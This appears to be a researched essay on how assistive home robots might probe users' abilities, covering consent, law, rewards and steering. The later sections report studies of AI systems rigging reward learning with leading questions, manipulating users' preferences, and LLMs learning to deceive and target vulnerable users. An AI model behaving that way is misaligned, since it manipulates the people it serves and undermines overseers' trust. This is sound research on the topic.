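People also differ in how easily they can catch an assistant's mistakes. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 417 publications on helping blind and partially sighted people. They argue that most AI agents rely on users who can check the agent's work, tolerate trial and error, and recover easily from mistakes. A blind user often can't check, and an error such as a misread medicine label may do them serious harm.

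This changes the earlier calculation about gherkins and onions, in which acting first was worth more than asking (0.92 to 0.9) because the user could exchange a wrong jar. Suppose a blind user notices the mistake only half the time before the jar is back in the cupboard. Acting first is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is less than 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

Hu and colleagues point out that blind people often rely on sound or touch to follow their surroundings while an assistant is talking to them, so spoken questions can interfere with this. For example, an offer of pickles could drown out the sound of a pan about to boil over. The review draws on tasks that researchers chose to study, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how often they occur.

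### Telling people about a test

If the person knows that a jar is there to test them, they may try harder than usual to reach it or refuse to take part. For this reason, clinicians hide the purpose of the clinical test of arm nonuse from patients. But a robot that hides the purpose of its tests makes the person an experimental subject without their knowledge, in their own home and perhaps for months.

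Telling people about a test may distort the results less than researchers fear. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports experiments with 2,254 people, some of whom were told what the researchers expected to find. This changed what they believed about the study, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. However, strangers online have little reason to impress a researcher, and the result may not hold for someone whose daughter might hear how they did.

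A robot could measure how being watched affects a person's behavior. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes a study of whether the threat of fact-checking makes state legislators more truthful. Some legislators got a letter warning them of the risks of being caught, some got no letter, and some got a neutral letter saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. Comparing the neutral letter with no letter isolates the effect of knowing one is being studied. In the kitchen, the robot could tell the person that for two weeks it will note which shelves they use, and change nothing else. If the person then starts taking jars down, the announcement alone probably caused the change.

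The person can also agree in advance to certain kinds of probe without being told about each one. They might know that the robot sometimes leaves a jar out to learn what they like, but not when it is doing so, which keeps most of the surprise. However, people forget what they agreed to, and consent to being offered pickles doesn't cover tests of what their shoulder can do. The consent should therefore be narrow, and the robot should renew it every few months. Some people with dementia could not consent at all, so a representative would have to decide for them. Even then, if the person pushes the jar away, the robot should treat that as refusing the test.

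Telling the person afterwards is a weaker alternative. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people rarely know about the experiments run on social media platforms. For sensitive topics, it suggests that researchers obtain consent or, where advance notice would distort the result, explain the experiment at the end. The robot could explain on Sunday why it left the jars out and offer to delete what it learned. This probably works only once, because the person may then suspect that any jar left out is another test.

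An off switch for probing lets the person change their mind at any time, provided the robot keeps helping just as well without the probes. The robot must not treat use of the switch as a sign of inability. It should also expect the remaining probe results to overstate the person's usual ability, since people will tend to leave probing on when they feel well.

For harmless probes, such as an offer, consent in advance and an off switch seem enough. A probe that involves a stretch should require new consent each time, even if asking makes the result a little less natural.

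### Do people object to experiments?

Suppose the robot tries a lower shelf for one week and a sturdy step for another, to see which works better. The person might accept either change and still dislike the trial. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported this pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. Participants rated the director's decision 3.9 out of 5 for appropriateness if they read that the director would print the precautions on badges, 4.4 if they read about posters, and 2.7 if they read about an experiment comparing the two.

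None of the scenarios mentioned consent. Yet in the four studies where the researchers analysed participants' explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%. An experiment with both is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody in this example dislikes experiments. When the researchers reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the less acceptable policy 3.44. Each participant had rated only one option, so the researchers had to pair ratings from different people.

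In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues then had 1,955 people rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower, on average, than the policy they each liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert argument cannot explain. But 37% ranked the experiment best.

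Experiment aversion may also depend on the wording. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found the aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six changed so many things at once that no one can tell why it disappeared.

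People seem more willing to choose an experiment than to judge it the morally best option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans how a programme to replace old refrigerators should approach poor households. 39% judged an experiment the morally best option. In a separate group, whose choices could take effect for 200 households, 72% chose an experiment. Members of that group might later earn money by predicting the results, so they had a reason to want the information.

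The person in the kitchen also has a reason to accept the robot's trial, since it should lead to better help. All these studies concern experiments on other people, so they can't show how many users would object to a trial at home. They do suggest that a sizeable minority might, and that some would object because they hadn't been asked, which a robot can easily avoid by asking first.

### What European law allows

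Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour, or is designed to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The developer need not have intended the distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, calls this a high threshold because the conditions must all be met.

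The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes a case similar to the jars, in which a toy gives children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, including climbing furniture and exploring high shelves. It also describes a robot that forces older people into activities against their will and seriously harms their mental health. The Commission adds that it is not targeting assistive robots in general. Offering someone pickles is clearly lawful under this article, but repeatedly raising the reward until a frail person climbs on a chair might not be.

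Secrecy alone does not make a probe illegal under Article 5. The Commission's guidelines exclude fake phishing emails that test employees without warning from the ban, since they teach something and do no significant harm. The guidelines also give consent some weight, so a language tutor that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and the user freely agrees. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

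The guidelines date from February 2025, and the Act has changed since. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 added new prohibited practices and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The transparency duties were not postponed, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that they have applied since 2 August 2026. They include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI, which is much less than telling them that the AI is testing them.

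Privacy law may matter more for ordinary probes. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted by the Council of European Dentists (2026), prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Information that a company infers can also count as sensitive, as Digital Watch explains in *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. A robot that concludes "can't raise the right arm above the shoulder" may therefore have created health data, even without a medical examination. "Doesn't like pickles" would not normally qualify. A robot could infer either from the same untouched shelf, so if it mistakes a dislike for an impairment, it may also create a false health record.

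A draft reform would have protected only information that directly reveals someone's health, which could have excluded such inferences. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that the European Commission removed this change from its final proposal. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the GDPR proposals and the AI amendments were being handled separately by June 2026, so the privacy rules could still change in other respects.

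The GDPR also requires fairness, which the Future of Privacy Forum explains as not handling people's data in unexpected or misleading ways. Someone who thinks the robot is holding out a jar just to help might be surprised to learn that it is recording how far they can stretch. A secret probe mild enough to be allowed under the AI Act could still break this rule.

### Asking first

The robot could avoid most of these burdens by asking, "Do you ever want anything from the top shelf?" If the person says no, it can stop there, without finding out whether they can reach the shelf or creating a health record. If they say yes, it can ask what gets in the way.

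The answers don't have to be very reliable. Suppose these questions lower the score by 0.2 in the example with A, B and C, and the robot acts on whatever the person tells it. Asking then does better than the best plan of offers and bonuses, which had a net value of 5.59, as long as the answers point to the right kind of help more than 58% of the time.

People can misjudge themselves, however. Flury and colleagues' patient 10 may have done so when reporting little use of an arm that was in fact active. Asking again doesn't correct this error, because someone who wrongly believes they would fall will give the same answer every week. Someone with severe dementia may not be able to answer at all.

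Some people know whether they can do a task but hide it. A person who fears being moved to a care home has a reason to say their shoulder is fine, and a person who would lose paid help by seeming able has a reason to say it isn't. The robot's rules about records therefore affect how honestly people answer. They are more likely to admit to a stiff shoulder if they control who finds out.

When the robot doubts an answer, it can say so instead of setting a secret test. If someone thinks they can't reach the jars, it might tell them that they reached a similar height last week and ask whether they would like to try while it steadies them. If they say no, it can fetch the jar.

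## Can a probe change the ability or the wish it measures?

When a robot reminds someone that they reached a similar height last week, it gives them a reason to trust their shoulder more. If they then take a jar down, the robot learns that they can reach it, but it has also made them more likely to try again. *Steering* is a change in a person's abilities, wishes or habits caused by a probe or by the help that follows it. This change is probably welcome, but steering makes the robot's earlier evidence about the person less reliable, and a robot that benefits from some changes more than others may end up causing the ones that benefit it most.

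### When the rewards stop

If a robot does the washing-up as a reward for reaching for a jar, the person may care less about reaching for jars once the reward ends than they did before it began. Psychologists study this by rewarding people for an activity, ending the reward, and measuring how much of the activity people do when they are free to do something else. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies and found that rewards usually reduced this later activity. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) pooled 142 randomised laboratory experiments in the same way.

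The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of −0.4 means that the average rewarded person later did less than about two thirds of the unrewarded people did.

| Reward for | Later activity, Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Later activity, Lehtivuori | Stated interest, Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | No clear effect |
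| Doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| Praise only | Increase | +0.33 | +0.26 |

A reward for trying resembles the first row, and a success bonus falls between the second and third. The figures give no strong reason to prefer either, but they suggest that praise is safer than both.

In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron and colleagues (2001) instead found from their own meta-analysis that rewards generally do no harm, and that rewards for uninteresting tasks make people do more of those tasks later. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* that the newest analysis by Cameron's group seemed to repeat earlier errors.

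The dispute matters less for the jars than for activities a person already enjoys. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* explains that the early experiments deliberately used such activities, such as drawing for the nursery children who had shown the most interest in it. Someone who never takes jars from the top shelf has little enthusiasm for the task that a reward could reduce. A robot should be more careful about rewarding a person for cooking if they already like to cook.

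The loss of interest may also be brief. Goswami (2016), in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement*, had people choose repeatedly between a 30-second number puzzle and a 30-second video. In the first study, some participants could earn five cents for each puzzle they solved during the middle ten choices. They chose the puzzle 88% of the time during those choices, against 61% in an unpaid group. On the first choice after the pay ended, they chose it less often than the unpaid group (53% against 72%), but over all 12 remaining choices the two groups were almost equal (66% against 65%).

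Ten studies with 1,098 people showed the same short dip, which Goswami attributes to people wanting a break. Twelve choices take only about six minutes, so these studies can't rule out a slower loss of interest. They do show that a robot could mistake a break for a lasting change if it checks too soon.

Studies of health rewards cover longer periods. When an app that had raised users' daily steps by about 900 cut its payments by 90%, daily steps fell by only 100 to 300 over eight weeks, according to *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity*. *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* followed 3,835 inactive people who became more active during a week of double points. Half of them relapsed within three weeks.

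That relapse would be a disappointing result for a health programme, but it is reassuring if a robot is meant to measure people without changing them. The other half had not relapsed by then, though some of them might have become more active even without the points.

### Attempts as practice

A reward that gets someone to reach for a jar also gives them practice. They may get better at reaching, or just become more confident. Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022), in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke*, describe both effects in stroke patients. In the virtual-reality work described earlier, patients did not know that the display was helping them, and credited themselves when they succeeded.

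Even asking people about a behavior can change it. In another study that Ballester and colleagues review, 30 stroke survivors wore motion sensors and answered questions on a phone about their arm use. They used the weak arm about ten minutes more over five days. Ballester and colleagues attribute the increase to the questions, though wearing the sensors may also have contributed.

Small changes like these could matter if they compound. Han, Arbib and Schweighofer explored this possibility in *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold* (2008), using a computer model of a person reaching with either arm. One part of the model controls the movements and gets more accurate with practice. Another part learns how well each arm performs and usually picks the one with the better record. To simulate a stroke, Han and colleagues removed some of the model's neurons that control the right arm.

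The damaged arm now missed its targets, so the model used it less, and the remaining neurons got less of the practice they needed to take over. Without therapy, the model went on avoiding the arm. After 1,000 reaches in which it had to use the damaged arm, the arm was accurate enough for the model to keep choosing it. Each time it did, the practice improved the arm further. There is therefore a threshold of use above which the arm improves without further therapy and below which it declines.

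Some evidence from patients supports such a threshold. In one large trial of therapy for the weak arm, arm use rose over the following year in about two thirds of the patients whose arm function scored above 3.5 out of 5 after treatment, and tended to fall in patients who scored lower. In a separate trial, patients who used the arm more after training tended to increase their use over the next six months.

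Neither result proves that use drives recovery. Patients with higher scores may have had milder strokes and better prospects anyway. The second result may also be partly an artefact, because a patient whose use rises over six months will have a higher average for those months than one who started at the same level and declined. Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the threshold. Some kind of cycle is plausible, but a robot shouldn't rely on a particular threshold for any one person.

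If the account is right, the help that follows a probe matters more than the probe itself. Stroke survivors make thousands of purposeful arm movements a day, so five test reaches will rarely push anyone across a threshold. A robot might do so if it takes over most of the lifting in a kitchen every day for a year. If it wrongly concludes that someone can't reach the top shelf and fetches everything from then on, the person could stop reaching and the shoulder could stiffen. A test a year later would then seem to show that the robot had been right.

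Physical support can have the same effect. The stroke patients who let a robot do most of the lifting also missed practice until its program began to withdraw help. Withdrawing help therefore helps to maintain an ability as well as measure it.

### Goals that an AI writes

After a successful probe, a robot might suggest a goal, such as taking down a jar without help twice a week. A recent experiment suggests that the person should write the goal instead. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half of them then wrote three personal goals based on what they had written. The others retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had written from their reflections.

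The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure than the goals people wrote themselves, and scored higher for quality (4.7 against 3.7 out of 5). But people felt less committed to the model's goals (4.5 against 6.1 out of 7). In a follow-up survey of 332 participants two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those who had received the model's.

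Participants given the model's goals were less likely to feel that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.9 against 6.3). They also felt less capable of achieving them (5.0 against 5.7), even though they rated them as less difficult. In terms of the jars, this resembles a fall in both u, the value of the result, and q, the perceived chance of success. A robot that set someone a goal and saw them ignore it could easily mistake the effect of setting the goal for an existing unwillingness.

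The two groups' goals differed in content as well as in who wrote them, so some people may simply have received goals that didn't suit them. The experiment also had no group without goals, so it can't show whether the model's goals were worse than none. Chi and colleagues found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities. A robot would probably do better to ask such people what they want to be able to do and help them put it into words, even though it might be especially likely to write goals for them.

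### Reasons to hide an ability

A person may also change their behaviour because of what the robot will do with the result. Economists call one version of this the *ratchet effect*. If a factory raises its targets whenever workers do well, the workers have a reason to hold back. In a laboratory experiment reported in 2011, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found a substantial ratchet effect when neither employers nor workers faced competition, but it almost disappeared when either side did. A person whose help depends on a single robot or a single assessor is closer to the situation without competition.

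In the model of the jars, with a success bonus of 3, C, who can reach the shelf, tries 62% of the time, and A, who can't, tries 13%. Suppose both know that if they succeed, the robot won't bring them the next two jars. Those jars are worth 4 to C and 16 to A. Multiplying these values by each person's chance of success gives an expected loss of 3.6 for C and 1.6 for A. C now tries 4% of the time and A 3%, so the robot can no longer use the bonus to tell them apart.

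Disability benefits are worth much more than two jars. Results from the effort tests described earlier fit this concern, since patients failed less often in studies that excluded people who stood to gain from failing. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the difference doesn't show how many people were concealing an ability.

Hiding an ability can also lead to losing it. If a robot is always in the kitchen, a person who wants to seem unable to reach the shelf must avoid reaching for it every day, and so loses the practice that would have kept their shoulder working.

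### When the robot prefers a particular answer

The way a robot is scored may give it an incentive to influence the result. Suppose its designers score it on how well it satisfies the wish it has learned. It scores 10 for leaving alone someone who wants that, but only 4 for fetching jars for someone who wants them, because fetching takes time. Suppose it can also predict that this person will say yes to "Would you like a jar?" and, out of politeness, no to "You don't need anything from up there, do you?" The robot will ask the second question, because a no lets it score 10 instead of 4.

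Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that would prevent this. A reward function, R, gives a score to every possible course of events. After a complete record of its actions and observations, h, the robot's learning process, ρ, assigns a probability to each reward function. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is

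e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R

The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of this average,

Σ P(h | h₀, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. A policy is a way of choosing actions, ξ is the robot's initial beliefs about the world, and the sum covers every way the record so far, h₀, could continue. In words, the robot may expect to learn something, but it can't expect its actions to push the average in a direction it chooses. The robot with two questions fails this condition, because one question is certain to produce "leave them alone" and the other is certain to produce "fetch the jars".

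The stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. This holds if some rule η links each possible world, μ, to the right reward function, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum covers the possible worlds. In words, facts outside the robot's control settle what the right goal is, and its actions only help it find out which facts are true. In the kitchen, this would hold if the person's real wish determined the answer to both questions.

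Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a program about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it tries to make the other side win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the program will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

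Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that could ask either of two parents whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided between the two goals and pursued the banker's reward. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. Likewise, a robot that gets less reward when it fetches things might never ask about the top shelf.

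Their remedy is to base the goal on the answer the person would have given if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. In the kitchen, the goal could depend on how the person would have answered a plainly worded question, no matter which question the robot actually asks. This worked in the simulation, where the agent knew what its parents would say. A real robot would have to estimate the answer. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Being able to correct a household robot is probably worth that risk.

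### When the wish itself changes

In the example with two questions, the person wanted the jars all along and the robot got a misleading answer. A robot could also change what the person wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by giving the person a mental state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each mental state has its own reward function, and the robot's actions can affect which state comes next.

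Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a robot that does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing)

A robot influences a person if its actions are likely to change the course of the person's mental states. By this definition, a probe influences someone if it builds their confidence or wears down their resistance.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. Over three rounds, his ratings add up to +100. A system that tries to maximise this total will therefore convert him, though he would have objected at the start.

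Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and none works well in every case. Suppose someone likes having jars fetched, but after a month of practice would prefer to get them without help. A robot that always follows their first wish will keep fetching. A robot designed to satisfy only their final wish may make them practice for the month, however much they dislike it. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing in every mental state they could reach. In several of the examples, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing.

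Making the agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click right away and loses the user's trust later.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) provides some evidence that trained systems do exploit people. Language models trained to get approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the rest properly. A developer who checked only the average effect of a robot's probes could miss this kind of harm.

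Kanwal and Tran go further in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), arguing that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including with AI. If so, a person may not yet have a settled wish for the robot to measure. Someone who has never thought about the top shelf may decide whether they want pickles only when the robot asks.

### Keeping the effects small

The simplest precaution is to use small, reversible probes. The healthy adults who switched hands when a robot resisted their dominant arm went back to using that arm once the resistance stopped. Lowering a shelf for a week may have as little lasting effect. But a robot can't undo a fall, or make someone forget that the jars are there. It also shouldn't try to reverse every change, since a person who discovers they can reach the shelf will usually be glad to know.

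A second precaution is to *follow up after the probe ends*. It has been tested more than the others, mostly in studies of rewards. The step-count and double-points studies suggest watching for weeks instead of a day. Han and colleagues proposed a similar schedule for therapy, in which patients train, wait, and train again only if their use of the arm has not increased by the end of the wait. In the jar example, the robot could stop offering rewards and watch for a month before deciding what help to give.

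Following up can't show what would have happened without the probe, so a robot could also choose at random which weeks to probe. It would need about 125 days in probed weeks and 125 in unprobed weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in jar-taking from 10% of days to 23%. Practice from a probed week also carries over into the next, which makes lasting effects look smaller than they are. Assigning whole households at random to receive probes or not would avoid both the long wait and the carryover. Goswami and Chi and colleagues randomised people in this way, but to study rewards and goals rather than a robot's probes.

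The last precaution is a rule that *no answer takes help away from the person*. The rule could mean that showing an ability may bring new options, such as a lower shelf, but the robot keeps fetching jars until the person tells it to stop. Answers must still affect the help in some way, or the robot would have no reason to probe. With that promise, C loses nothing by reaching for a jar and responds to the bonus as before.

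Nobody seems to have tested this rule with an assistive robot, but it follows from the economics of the ratchet effect, which depends on employers being unable to commit themselves in advance. In a kitchen, the robot would only waste a few minutes fetching jars for someone who could get them. A benefits agency could promise not to reassess people for a fixed period after they try something new, though it could hardly promise to pay everyone forever. In either setting, people who keep help they don't need may lose some practice. The robot can tell them this and let them decide whether to keep the help.
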